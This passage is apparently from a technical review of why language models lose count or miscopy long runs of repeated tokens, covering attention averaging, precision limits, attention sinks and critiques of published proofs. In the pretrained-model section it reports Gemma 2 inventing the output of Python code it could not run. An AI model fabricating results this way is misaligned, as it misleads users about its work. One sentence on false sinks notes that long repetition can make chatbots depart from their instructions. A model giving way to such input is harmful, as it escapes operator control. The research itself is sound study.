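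In their most informative experiment, Wen and colleagues kept the length at 1,000 symbols and varied only the amount of repetition. They filled each string by repeating a short block of a's and b's, then flipped each symbol with probability p. A block of m symbols survives unchanged with probability (1 − p)^m. For blocks of four, a 2% flip rate leaves 92% of the blocks intact, while a 25% rate leaves 32%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus all copied less accurately as more blocks stayed intact. A person would probably copy the more repetitive strings more accurately, since a nearly regular pattern is easier to describe than a messy one.

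A model can copy text by matching context or by tracking position, and repetition makes the first method unreliable. To match context, the model takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same stretch in the original, and writes whatever came next there. This works for random text, where even a short stretch usually occurs only once. In a periodic string, the same stretch occurs in many places, and a flipped symbol nearby can make what follows differ between them. To copy by position, the model works out that the next item is, say, number 212 and fetches item 212 from the original. This is correct for any string, but the distance back to the matching item depends on the length of the original, so the model cannot learn one fixed distance.

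Wen and colleagues think that large models use a mixture of the two. Their direct evidence comes from a small two-layer transformer trained to copy strings of up to 100 symbols. Some of its attention went to the markers around the original, which can help establish position, and some matched local context. When it failed on a string of 100 symbols, the last layer attended to the correct position but also to wrong positions nearby, at regular intervals. GPT-5.5's errors are consistent with this explanation, but whether it works the same way is a guess.

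Guo and colleagues point out that in the extreme case, where every item in a row is identical, confusing one position with another does no harm until the end, so the only hard decision is when to stop. This fits the overruns and early stops in both their test and Chroma's.

Copying accuracy also depends on the kind of text. In *When Copying Is Hard* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro reproduced passages of code exactly 97% of the time, but passages of literature only 77% and contracts 56%. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) suggests that training is partly responsible for copying errors. Training reduces the average error per token, which does not guarantee that a long output is entirely correct. Later training for helpful and concise replies may also lead a model to summarize repetitive material instead of writing it all out. Neither of the studies of repetitive strings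 tested the flagship models of autumn 2026.

### Copying the row from the counting test

The tests so far used different models and prompts from those in the counting catalogue, so the limits they found are hard to compare with CC. Dai and Fan tested copying in two models with the same comma-separated row of a's that they used for counting. They gave each model a single tool and required it to call that tool with an exact copy of the row. They compared the number of items in the call with the number in the prompt, and fitted a boundary in the same way as for CC.

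| Model | CC | Exact copying up to | Errors beyond that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 | 420 | leaves out blocks, 50 to 200 items too few |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 448 | duplicates items, too many in total |

Copying should be easier than counting because each item in the copy has a counterpart in the original, which Dai and Fan call an anchor. The model can look back at the original and its partial copy before each step. Both models copied further than they could count, but still failed at a few hundred items. When the items are identical, the anchor shows what to write next but not how many items remain.

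This task involves no arithmetic, so errors in adding up or in writing a number cannot be the only cause of trouble with long rows. Gemini 3.7 Flash's mistakes support this conclusion. When counting, it often gave a total exactly 100 too low, and when copying, it left out blocks containing a round number of items. It may work through the row in large blocks and skip some of them in both tasks.

The two models differ in how far their copying limits exceed their counting limits. Gemini 3.7 Flash's counting limit ranged from 290 to 394 across scans, close enough to its copying limit of 420 that both could have much the same cause. Claude Sonnet 5 can copy rows five times as long as those it can count. At 100 items, it still reproduces the row perfectly but usually gives the wrong total, so its miscounting must have a cause other than losing the row. Two models are too few to show which pattern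 is more typical. Dai and Fan also note that the test does not separate mistakes in reading the row, tracking the current position, and deciding when to stop.

Errors like these matter for agents, which often have to pass data from their context to a tool. If the data contains several hundred repeated items, the tool may receive the wrong number of them without any error message. Dai and Fan suggest passing a reference to the stored data instead, so the model never has to write it out.

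## Why attention measures proportions and not totals

An attention head outputs a weighted average, which reflects the proportions of the items and not their number. With equal weights, the three apples and one pear in the earlier example gave 0.75 for apples, and six apples and two pears would give the same. To output a total, a transformer has to get it another way, and the known ways need more precision as the total grows.

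### Writing a sequence twice

Take a simplified transformer with no positional encoding and no causal mask, so that every token attends to every other and order has no effect. Barbero and colleagues compare what it does with the strings "10" and "1100". For a head at the position of a zero, let A be the exponential of its score for a zero and B the exponential of its score for a one. Let v₀ and v₁ be the two values. The head outputs

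for "10": (A v₀ + B v₁) / (A + B)

for "1100": (2A v₀ + 2B v₁) / (2A + 2B)

The twos cancel, so each zero in the longer string gets the same update as the zero in the shorter string, and the same holds for the ones. The MLP block turns equal states into equal states, so the next layer starts with the same two states in the same proportions, and the twos cancel again. Adding layers or heads or using larger weights doesn't change this.

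Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* that a transformer without positional encodings gives the same output for any two strings in which every symbol makes up the same share. They called this property proportion invariance. Such a network cannot tell whether the number of a's is even, because it gives the same output for "ab", which has one, and "aabb", which has two. But it can tell whether a string has more a's than b's, since that depends only on their proportions.

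*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers can also make far more complicated comparisons, deciding any combination of polynomial inequalities between token counts. For example, they can decide whether the square of the number of a's exceeds the number of b's times the number of c's. Doubling the string multiplies both sides by four, so the answer still depends only on proportions, and a network can compute it without being able to report any of the counts.

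Real models have a causal mask, and most have some positional encoding. The mask alone lets a model distinguish "10" from "1100", but only from the second layer on. In "1100", the first zero attends to two ones and itself, a mixture that doesn't occur at any position in "10".

The mask does not help with a homogeneous sequence, which consists of n copies of one token. Every value is the same vector v, so the head outputs w(1)v + … + w(n)v, which equals v whatever the individual weights are, because they sum to 1. Rotary encoding does not help either, because it changes the weights but not the values. Every copy therefore has the same state after each layer, whether the sequence has 3 copies or 3,000. An absolute encoding would avoid this, because it gives the copies different starting vectors.

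### One token that differs

In practice, the row of copies is never the whole input. Many models place a special start token before every text, and that one token is enough for the model to recover the total. If a head gives the same score to the start token and the n copies after it, each of the n + 1 tokens has a weight of 1/(n + 1). If the start token has the value 1 and the copies have the value 0, the output at the last copy is x = 1/(n + 1), and an MLP block can compute the total as n = 1/x − 1.

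*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) uses this method to compute the length of the input in a small programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. *Tracr* (2023), which presents a compiler from that language to transformer weights, uses the method to count the tokens that a head selects. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) uses it to prove that a transformer with a causal mask can compute each token's position without positional encoding. The paper adds that instructions at the start of a prompt can take the place of the start token.

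The question in Dai and Fan's counting prompt could serve as a fixed reference for the count, because it came before the row and its length stayed the same. Commas make up about half of the row at any length, so they could not serve this purpose.

The weight on the start token shrinks as the row grows, and the difference between neighbouring totals shrinks much faster:

| Copies | Weight on the start token | Drop when one more copy is added |
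|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0909 | 0.0076 |
| 50 | 0.0196 | 0.00038 |
| 300 | 0.00332 | 0.000011 |
| 627 | 0.00159 | 0.0000025 |

The last row is the highest counting capacity in Dai and Fan's catalogue. The drop equals 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), so ten times as many copies make the drop about a hundred times smaller. At 300 copies, an error of 0.2% in the weight moves the recovered total by 0.6, enough to make the rounded answer wrong. A shift of 0.002 in the start token's score causes an error that large, even before any rounding in the arithmetic.

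The MLP block could learn to correct for a constant shift, so only shifts that vary with the wording of the prompt, the choice of letter or the length of the row are a problem. This variation may partly explain why the same model can count one symbol much further than another, but nobody has shown that large models count by this method.

### The cost of reading the total back

Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, calculated what it takes to undo this compression in about the smallest model that can count. It has one layer with one attention head, and no MLP block or positional encoding. The model has to count the spaces in a row of spaces and letters that ends in a distinct marker.

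The marker can have a different score from a space. Let γ be the marker's attention weight divided by the weight of one space. With n spaces, the head's output lies n/(n + γ) of the way from the marker's vector to the space's vector. If γ = 1, one space moves the output halfway, so all larger totals fall in the second half. If γ is much larger than any of the totals, the outputs all stay near the marker's vector, and the steps between them are almost even but only about 1/γ of the distance between the two vectors.

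In the simplest version, the model reads its position on the line and multiplies it by γ, giving γn/(n + γ), which is too low by n²/(n + γ). To keep this error below one half for every total up to 300, γ has to be about 180,000. Shaffy and colleagues prove that any linear readout needs a γ of at least about 22,000 at that length, and that the required γ grows with the square of the longest row.

A large γ is easy to produce because scores pass through an exponential, so a gap of about 12.1 between two scores is enough for a γ of 180,000. Magnifying steps of 1/180,000 into whole units is harder, because the magnification comes from the product of two weight vectors, and both have to grow in proportion to the highest total.

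Layer normalization, a step in real models that rescales each token's vector to a standard size, changes how fast the weights must grow. If the longest row has length L, the norm of the largest weight vector grows as L without normalization. It grows as L^(3/2) with a fixed normalization after attention, and as L^(3/4) if the model can also learn a scale for each entry. A fixed normalization before attention limits the scores, which caps the total however large the readout weights are. The weights don't have to grow if attention has no softmax. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) likewise identifies the softmax as an obstacle to counting in small trained networks.

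Language models pick the vocabulary entry with the highest score rather than using a linear readout. Shaffy and colleagues also analyse a highest-score readout, with one vector for each possible total. Its weights can stay bounded at any length, because the values representing the totals get closer together but stay in order, and the readout only has to score the right total above its neighbours. However, in models they trained, the right total's smallest lead over the runner-up fell from about 0.001 for rows of up to 100 to about 0.000001 for rows of up to 1,000. At 1,000, only one of three training runs produced a model that was right on every input.

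Exact counting is still possible with averaging at any fixed length, but as the length grows, the right answer depends on smaller and smaller differences, which training has to get right. Shaffy and colleagues suggest that training may enlarge a model's weights only as far as the training lengths require, which would leave them too small for longer rows. This is a hypothesis for models with more than one layer.

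### Counting many kinds of token

Yehudai and colleagues study rows that contain many kinds of token. In their main task, query count, the model has to report how often the last token occurs in the row. The difficulty depends on the length n, the number m of kinds of token, and the number d of entries in each token's vector.

If token vectors have enough entries, each kind of token can have its own. In the row a a b b a c c d a, let "a" be (1, 0, 0, 0), "b" be (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. A head that weights all nine tokens equally outputs (4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9). Multiplying this by 9, the length of the row, gives the count of each kind of token, (4, 2, 2, 1), and an MLP block can pick out the count for the last token. Yehudai and colleagues prove that one layer with one head can do this for a row of any length when the vectors have at least as many entries as there are kinds of token.

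The proof writes the head's output as a sum, but attention produces an average, so the model also needs to know n, the number of tokens attended to, and multiply by it. According to the paper's appendix, averaging makes counting impossible without positional information, but marking the last position is enough to fix this. With equal weights, however, the marked token contributes 1/n, which the network still has to invert. The histogram keeps different kinds of token separate, but the model still has to recover the total.

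Most language models have a vocabulary size, m, much larger than the number of entries in each vector, d. For example, *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters, 1,024 entries per vector and a vocabulary of 49,152. The token vectors therefore cannot all be perpendicular, so each kind of token adds a little to the counts of others. If m is at least 2d and the vectors have length 1, some pair must have a dot product with an absolute value of at least 1/√(2d − 1), which is 0.022 for 1,024 entries. At that value, about 45 copies of one token in the pair would change the count of the other by one. For some rows, the error of the histogram method is at least on the order of √n.

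This result is about the worst pair of tokens and one particular method. It does not apply to the letter rows in the counting catalogue, which contain only letters and commas. A model with thousands of entries per vector can easily keep these tokens apart, yet every model eventually loses count of them.

### Attending only to the matches

CountAttend, the other method that Yehudai and colleagues describe, works with far fewer entries, since d only has to exceed the logarithm of m. The last token gives a high score T to tokens identical to itself and a score near 0 to all others. Nearly all the attention is split evenly among the c matching tokens, so each gets a weight of about 1/c. A positional signal marks the last token so that only its own weight reaches the output, and an MLP block then turns 1/c into c.

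In the nine-token example, a score of T = 2.89 makes the exponential 18 for each of the four a's and 1 for each of the other five tokens. The last "a" has a weight of 18/(4 × 18 + 5) = 0.234. The inverse of this weight is 4.28, which rounds to the correct answer of 4. Longer rows contain more non-matching tokens, so T has to grow with the logarithm of n. The method doesn't use n itself, because it computes the count directly from the weight.

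The MLP block has to compute 1/x for values of x between 1/n and 1, but a standard MLP block can only produce a curve made of straight segments. Yehudai and colleagues build one with four neurons for each possible count, so its width grows in proportion to n, and they conclude that the method is impractical for long contexts.

The paper also claims that no narrower block can work, but its proof contains an error. The proof uses an inequality to show that a new straight piece is needed at least every three counts, but the inequality fails for every count above 3. A single straight line stays within 0.5 of the right answer for all counts from 82 to 100. At higher counts, each piece can cover even more counts, so the number of pieces needed grows only roughly with the square root of n.

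Current models are wide enough to do this. The 1.3-billion-parameter model above has 16,384 neurons in each MLP block, enough for counts up to 4,096 even at four neurons per count. The steepness of the curve is a more serious obstacle. The line has a slope of about −8,000 around a count of 100 and about −1,000,000 at 1,000, and the slope multiplies any error in the weight. This is the same loss of precision as with the start token, except that it depends on the number of matches instead of the length of the row.

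### A general bound on the error

A network might use methods other than the histogram and CountAttend, so Yehudai and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for any method and any number of layers, provided the weights stay within fixed limits.

The proof starts from crowding. If m vectors of length at most R have to fit into d dimensions, some two of them must be no further apart than 2R/(m^(1/d) − 1). Call the two tokens with the closest vectors u and v, and consider two rows:

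- N copies of u, followed by u
- N copies of v, followed by u

The task is to count the last token, so the right answers are N + 1 and 1. But attention over identical copies returns the vector of a single copy, as shown above, so N has no effect on the states of the copies. The two rows therefore differ, as far as the network is concerned, only by the small distance between u and v. Each layer can enlarge that distance by a limited factor. If the outputs end up closer together than N, the network must get at least one of the rows wrong. With N for the number of copies in front, the error on one of the two rows is at least

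N/2 − (H K₁ K₂)^L · R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

Here L is the number of layers and H the number of heads per layer. K₁ limits how much a value matrix can stretch a vector, and K₂ limits how much an MLP block can enlarge the difference between two inputs.

If the limits are fixed, the error must eventually grow with N, but this restriction is very weak at practical sizes. In the same 1.3-billion-parameter model, which has 24 layers, the subtracted term is about 1.6 billion even if H K₁ K₂ is only 2 and R is 1. The bound therefore excludes nothing until the row has more than three billion tokens. Counting the residual connections, which the formula leaves out, would raise that number.

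The paper also incorrectly states that m^(1/d) approaches 1 as the vocabulary grows. It
 rises with the vocabulary size, m, and approaches 1 as the number of entries in each vector, d, grows. With 1,024 entries, doubling the vocabulary raises it by less than 0.1%. The bound has no threshold at d = m. The "sharp theoretical phase transition" in the abstract marks where the histogram method stops working, and does not show that all other methods fail there.

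The proof also treats all N copies as identical, which excludes absolute positional encodings. The two rows have the same length, so the network must tell u from v. The bound does not address whether it could tell 300 copies of u from 301.

### Finding the most frequent token

Yehudai and colleagues also consider a harder task, reporting how many times the most frequent token occurs. They prove a limit for a single layer that holds however large the weights are. The limit comes from set disjointness, a standard problem in communication theory in which two people, Alice and Bob, each hold a subset of the same n items. To be certain whether their sets overlap, they must exchange at least n bits in the worst case.

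A row of tokens can encode this problem. Alice writes the first half. For each item in her set she writes a token that stands for it, and for each missing item a filler token that occurs nowhere else. Bob writes the second half in the same way with his own fillers. If Alice holds items 1 and 3 and Bob holds 2 and 3, the row is

s₁ y₂ s₃ z₁ s₂ s₃

The token s₃ occurs twice because both sets contain item 3. If the sets did not overlap, no token would occur more than once. A model that finds the highest count has therefore solved set disjointness.

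Alice and Bob can also run the attention layer together. Each adds up the exponentials for one half of the row, and they exchange the results to get the softmax total. Alice then sends her part of the weighted average, and Bob adds his and applies the MLP block. For h heads and numbers of p bits, they exchange on the order of d × h × p bits. Since they must exchange n bits to solve the problem, d × h × p must grow at least in proportion to n or m, whichever is smaller. A bigger MLP block doesn't change this requirement, because Bob runs it alone after the exchange.

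This argument makes no assumption about the size of the weights, but it covers only one layer. In a deeper network, every position can pass information to the next layer, so the exchange is less limited. Even one layer can easily meet the requirement. The 1.3-billion-parameter model has 32 heads with 128 numbers each, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number, which is more than the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The theorem also doesn't apply to a row that repeats one token, because the difficulty comes from having many different tokens.

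For deeper networks, Yehudai and colleagues again have to limit how much small changes in the input can change the output. They compare a row of n copies of one token with a row in which a very similar token replaces half the copies. The highest count falls from n to n/2 although the vectors barely change, so the network's sensitivity must grow at least as fast as √n. They also show that one layer is enough when d equals m and the MLP block's width is on the order of m². This construction again treats the average as a sum, so it also needs n.

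### Small transformers trained to count

These theorems concern which networks exist, but training may not produce those networks. To check what it does produce, Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on random rows of 50, 100 or 200 tokens. The vectors had 16, 32 or 64 entries, and the vocabulary ranged from 16 to 512 tokens. The models had to report how many times each token in the vocabulary appeared.

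The models did much better than guessing with small vocabularies, and their errors grew steadily as the vocabulary grew. Once the vocabulary was well above the number of vector entries, they did no better than a guess of the average count. Models with 64 entries beat that guess up to larger vocabularies than models with 16 did. Adding layers and heads also reduced the error, but it still rose with the vocabulary.

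These results fit the idea that crowded vectors make counting harder, but the measure exaggerates the trend. Yehudai and colleagues divide each error by the expected count, which falls as more kinds of token share the same row, so a constant absolute error would look worse as the vocabulary grows. The gradual rise is also hard to reconcile with the sharp drop they describe at d = m.

Models with three layers and three heads barely beat guessing at identifying the most frequent token, even with a vocabulary of 16 and vectors of up to 64 entries. Every token could have had its own entry, so crowding cannot explain the failure. Either training failed to find a solution, or the MLP blocks were too narrow for the simple one.

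When models trained on rows of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 32 had to count in rows of up to 400, their errors rose sharply as soon as the rows exceeded 50 tokens. Yehudai and colleagues take this as a failure to learn a general method of counting. However, the models used learned position vectors, and training on rows of 50 tokens leaves the vectors for later positions close to their random starting values. A model could therefore fail on longer rows even if its method of counting were sound.

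The same problem arises with tokens that never appeared in training. Yehudai and colleagues replaced the learned token vectors with fixed random ones, or fed in each token's number directly, and with either change the models could count unfamiliar tokens too. This suggests that, at least for unfamiliar tokens, much of the failure came from untrained vectors.

### Four pretrained models

Yehudai and colleagues also tested four pretrained language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Phi 3.5 Mini and Qwen 2.5 3B. Each prompt showed an array of 5 to 30 numbers, drawn from 2, 4 or 8 different values, and asked how many times one value occurred. The models had to answer immediately with a single number. The researchers used ten random arrays for each combination of array length and number of different values.

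Llama and Gemma became much less accurate as the arrays got longer. Qwen and Phi made far smaller errors, but these also tended to grow with length, especially when there were more values. Yehudai and colleagues attribute the difference to training, since Qwen's data included a lot of code and mathematics and Phi's was mostly synthetic text about logical problems. They still conclude that the remaining decline is "an inherent property of the architecture".

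The experiment does not support such a strong conclusion. The four models have broadly similar architectures, so the large gap between them suggests that training is the cause, as the researchers say. In Dai and Fan's tests, some models counted hundreds of identical letters with reasoning off, so errors on arrays of 30 numbers cannot be the limit of what attention allows. Crowding is also an unlikely cause, because the models had to distinguish at most eight values, in vectors with thousands of entries.

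The prompt also stated the length of the array, so a model that had found the target's share could have multiplied it by that length, without inverting a small weight. To count correctly in an array of 30 numbers, it would have needed the share to within about 1.7 percentage points. Llama and Gemma failed even when given the length, so something besides the missing total must have gone wrong, such as measuring the share, doing the multiplication or choosing the answer.

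Finally, Yehudai and colleagues let Gemma 2 reason step by step before answering, but its errors still grew with array length. On longer arrays, it often wrote a short Python program and made up the output because it could not run code, in one case answering 10 instead of 11. When it did go through the array item by item, it could still miscount. In an array of 20 numbers with six 2s, it added a 2 that was not there and answered 7.

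## Why long runs of the same token come to look alike

To answer 300 for one run of tokens and 301 for a longer one, a model needs a different final state for each. Each extra copy changes an attention average less than the one before, so the two states may be too close for the model to distinguish. Barbero and colleagues call this representational collapse. Another explanation is that a long run can mistakenly trigger the mechanism that normally marks the first token of a text.

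### Repeating the last token once more

Barbero and colleagues compare any text of n tokens with the same text plus a second copy of its last token. They prove that, for any fixed number of layers, the difference between the two final states falls below any chosen threshold once n is large enough. The correct counts of that token differ by one, so a model with limited numerical precision must eventually get at least one of them wrong.

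The proof starts with a single attention step. Both texts end in the same token, so the last position has the same starting vector and the same query. The attention weights differ because the longer text has an extra token and its earlier tokens are one place further from the end. The extra token has little effect in a long text, because no token in a text of n tokens can have a weight above e^δ/n, where δ is the largest possible gap between two scores. If positional information fades with distance, the shift also has little effect, because it barely changes the scores of distant tokens, and nearby tokens make up a smaller share of the text as it grows.

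The two weighted averages therefore converge. The MLP block turns nearly equal inputs into nearly equal outputs, so the next layer starts with nearly equal states and the same reasoning applies there.

The theorem applies only when both texts end in the same token, because the last token's starting vector stays in the residual stream. It therefore does not cover the test in which Gemini 1.5 missed a zero at the end of a row of ones. Barbero and colleagues attribute that failure to over-squashing, in which a model becomes less sensitive to a token because its information has too few paths to the last position.

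The assumption about position is essential. Barbero and colleagues show this with two lists of scores, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …. The attention weights they produce differ by a total of 0.92, out of a possible 2, however long the lists are. A position encoding that kept changing the scores of distant tokens in this way could prevent long runs from coming to look alike.

For rotary encoding, the researchers took the assumption of fading from the paper that introduced the method. They acknowledge later work showing that the fading depends on the particular queries and keys, and they leave an exact treatment to future research. In a simulation with one untrained layer and random vectors, the states converged at similar lengths with all four options they tried, including no positional encoding. Many newer models have no positional encoding in their global layers, so those layers meet the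 assumption automatically.

The theorem does not specify the length at which the collapse begins. If a head can produce a score gap δ of 10, e^δ is about 22,000, so a single token can receive half the attention even with 22,000 other tokens in the context.

### When rounding hides one more copy

The precision of the numbers determines how close two states can get before they become identical. Many language models use bf16, a 16-bit format with 128 evenly spaced numbers between one power of two and the next. Neighbouring numbers differ by 0.4 to 0.8%, depending on where they fall in that range.

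The head from the previous section gives equal weight to a start token and n copies of the repeated token, so its output is 1/(n + 1). One more copy lowers this to 1/(n + 2), a relative drop of 1/(n + 2).

| Copies | Output | Relative drop with one more copy | Relative bf16 spacing | Drop divided by spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0909 | 8.3% | 0.54% | 15.5 |
| 50 | 0.0196 | 1.9% | 0.62% | 3.1 |
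| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.98% | 0.62% | 1.6 |
| 128 | 0.0078 | 0.77% | 0.39% | 2.0 |
| 180 | 0.0055 | 0.549% | 0.552% | 0.99 |
| 256 | 0.0039 | 0.388% | 0.392% | 0.99 |
| 627 | 0.0016 | 0.16% | 0.48% | 0.33 |

From 180 copies on, the drop is smaller than the spacing. Lengths 189 and 190 are the first two that round to the same number. Around 627 copies, about three neighbouring lengths share each number.

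This example illustrates the problem but doesn't predict where a real model will fail. It follows one number in one head, while a real model has many heads and thousands of entries per state. Several rounded numbers together can distinguish run lengths that a single number can't. Software also often computes the softmax with 32-bit numbers and rounds only afterwards.

Other steps can lose the difference sooner. In bf16, the representable numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart. If the head adds its output to a residual stream entry in that range, rounding will usually erase the 0.0004 difference between 50 and 51 copies.

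The counting results don't support a limit near 180 either. The median capacity in Dai and Fan's catalogue is 50. GPT-5.4 counted to 212 in a separate scan that capped replies at 128 tokens, too few to tally the row.

Barbero and colleagues also expect the states to merge at shorter lengths under quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to make it run faster.

### Measurements in Gemma 7B

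Barbero and colleagues looked for the collapse in Gemma 7B, an open-weight model Google released in 2024. They asked it how many 1s were in a row of them, then added another 1 and compared the last-layer states for the two rows. At about 50 digits, the difference was already close to the smallest that the number format can represent.

Random digits delayed the collapse. These rows ended in either a single 1 or two 1s, and the difference between the two kinds of row still shrank as the rows got longer. The collapse also occurred when the question came before the row.

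Gemma's 50 digits match the median capacity in the counting catalogue, but this may be a coincidence because the models and prompts differ. A model that immediately answers correctly for both 200 and 201 copies must reach a different final state for each. GPT-5.4's count of 212 therefore shows that a collapse at 50 is not a general limit of transformers.

### Adding commas

If identical adjacent tokens cause the problem, breaking up the run should help. Barbero and colleagues asked Gemma 7B to copy a long row of ones. The model's internal states for rows of neighbouring lengths became nearly identical when the ones were unbroken, but stayed well apart when a comma followed every third digit.

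This comparison may overstate how much the commas help. Rows such as "111,11" and "111,111" differ by one digit and end at different places in a group of three, so the nearest comma is enough to tell them apart. It can't distinguish rows that differ by three digits, because they end at the same place in a group. The researchers also measured only the states, not whether Gemma copied the row more accurately.

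Commas improve counting in most models. In Dai and Fan's panel, 15 of 16 models counted further with commas between the letters than with spaces, and the typical model lost about a third of its counting capacity with spaces. Venkatesh found that commas corrected the count of ten repeated words in two of three small models that failed with spaces.

Commas may help mainly through familiarity, since comma-separated lists are common in ordinary text. A second token between the copies cannot explain the benefit by itself, because section signs also provide one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did even worse with them than with spaces.

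Regular commas also cannot remove the limit the theorem describes. If a comma follows every letter, each new item adds two tokens, but their combined weight still shrinks towards zero as the row grows. The rows in the counting catalogue were punctuated this way, and models still lost count.

### Attention sinks

The explanation based on a text's first token starts from the softmax, which makes the attention weights in a head sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. Trained models usually put the spare weight on an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. The sink is most often the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a 2026 survey, reports that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often has the highest weight in 98% of heads.

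Models depend on the first few tokens in their context. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes early attempts to save memory by keeping only a window of recent tokens. Predictions became drastically worse as soon as the first tokens dropped out of the window, and keeping four of them restored the quality.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, 2025) argue that attention sinks protect against the averaging that makes states alike. In a typical prompt, Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on the start token. One head in Gemma 7B illustrates the protection: it attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start token, whose value vector is very small, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

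To test the idea, these researchers changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and traced how far the change spread through the model's states. It spread much further when they removed the start token. A sink therefore limits how much tokens mix, but only if the model can identify the token that should serve as the sink.

### A run that resembles a first token

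*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama 2 7B distinguishes the first token from later ones. The model uses rotary encoding, so no token's starting vector contains its position. The first attention layer works around this with heads that give more weight to tokens different from the current one. The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, which gives it a distinctive output.

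In the next layer, two neurons in the MLP block respond to that output and add a very large vector to the token's state. Later layers give the token a high weight. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces sinks to one layer that abruptly enlarges the first token's state, and finds that the enlarged state points in almost the same direction for every input.

A long run of one token disrupts this method. Far into the run, nearly all the tokens that a position can attend to are copies of its own token, so the first attention layer produces almost the same output as it does for a token on its own. The neurons respond to this output too, which turns the copies into false sinks.

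Yona and colleagues prove that the resemblance grows with the run. Take k ordinary tokens followed by n copies of one token. The k tokens can have a total weight of at most k e^δ/n, and the rest goes to copies that all have the same value. If r is the length of the longest value vector, the attention output in the first layer differs from that of a single token by at most

2 r k e^δ / n

If the run is ten times as long, this bound is a tenth as large. The proof then extends the convergence to all the layers, using the same kind of argument as Barbero and colleagues.

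The distance between n copies and a single token shrinks roughly as 1/n, while in the start-token example the distance between n and n + 1 copies shrinks as 1/n². A model can therefore stop distinguishing 300 copies from 301 long before it confuses 300 copies with one.

### Evidence for false sinks

Yona and colleagues gave Llama 2 a short prefix followed by up to 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla". They compared the first layer's output for the repeated token with its output for the same token alone. The two outputs converged as the number of copies grew. In later layers, repeated copies of "the" received about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence.

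The researchers also set the suspected neurons to zero. This sharply reduced the size of the states both for the start token and for the repeated tokens, so the same neurons cause the enlargement in both cases. They found such neurons in four models, but a run had to be long to set them off:

| Model | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 |
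| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 |

Most models lose count at far shorter lengths than these. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, has a capacity of 28 in Dai and Fan's panel. False sinks are therefore unlikely to explain ordinary counting errors.

They are a better candidate for failures on very long runs. In Chroma's copying test, the Gemini models began producing stray text at 500 to 750 words, and Qwen3-8B at about 5,000. These lengths are similar to those in the table, but Chroma did not examine the models' internal states, so the connection is a guess. Long repetition has also made some chatbots depart from their instructions.

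Yona and colleagues also developed a fix. It copies the sink neuron's activation at the second token of the prompt, where it is normally low, to every later position, so that only the first token can become a sink. In sample outputs, a Llama model kept repeating the word with the fix but drifted into unrelated prose without it.

The repair had little effect on other abilities. Across three models and five standard benchmarks, score changes ranged from −1.83 to +0.97 percentage points, although Mistral's scores fell slightly on all five. The researchers did not test whether the repair improves counting or makes a model stop at the right length.

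The account also has gaps. Some words, including "Another", "bit" and "dust", produced no false sinks in Llama 2 no matter how often they were repeated. The way the first attention layer detects the first token is specific to Llama 2, so the other models must reach the same result somewhat differently.

### Models that keep their sinks

The type of positional encoding affects whether a run disrupts the sink. In *Attention Needs to Focus*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models sequences of one repeated token. In Llama 2 and BLOOM, whose encodings depend on relative position, the first token no longer stood out, and attention spread evenly except that it declined with distance. This fits Yona and colleagues' account, since no token can stand out if they all look like the first.

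GPT-2 kept its sink because it uses an absolute position encoding, which gives each copy a different starting vector. GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, kept its sink because each attention head has a learned number in the denominator of its softmax. This number absorbs attention like an extra token whose value vector is zero. If it has the same weight as γ copies of the repeated token, then n copies give an output of n/(n + γ) times their common value vector, which still depends on n.

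However, a stable sink is not enough for accurate counting. The 20- and 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS models that Dai and Fan ran locally had capacities of only 36 and 48.

Several newer designs also handle spare attention differently. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* explains that some have a gate that lets a head output nothing, which removes the need for a sink. DeepSeek V4 has a learned sink like GPT-OSS's, but its first token can still receive substantial attention, according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026). Yona and colleagues found false sinks in four older models with at most 8 billion parameters each, so their results may not apply to newer or larger models.

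### Mixed rows and repeated rows

Dai and Fan found that mixing other items into a row made counting harder, which suggests that long runs are not the main obstacle. They varied the number of target items and the length of the row separately, and had six open-weight models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, answer immediately. The models were right less than half the time on mixed rows, at counts they could manage in a row of identical letters.

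Dai and Fan conclude that the limit does not come from long runs of identical tokens. Their result shows that models can miscount without such runs, but runs could still cause errors too. In a mixed row, the model must also separate the target from the other tokens, so it could miscount the two kinds of row for different reasons.

Another apparent counterexample used lists too short to settle the matter. Venkatesh found no sign that attention collapsed onto a few positions in lists of ten words, in five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Gemma's states merged at 50 digits, and a false sink needed 450 copies.

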